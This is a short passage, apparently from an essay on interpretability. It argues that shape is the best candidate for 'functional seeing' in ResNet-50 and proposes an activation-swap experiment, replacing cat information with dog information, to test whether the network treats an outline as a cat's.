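The outweighed shape is the best candidate for functional seeing, because the output probably uses it and the wrong answer comes from giving it too little weight. But shape is not a high-level category. Evidence that ResNet-50 responds to a cat's outline doesn't yet show that it responds to the outline as a cat's. A researcher could test this by replacing only the "cat" information in its activations with "dog" information, leaving the details of the outline unchanged, and measuring whether cat scores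 fall and dog scores rise.
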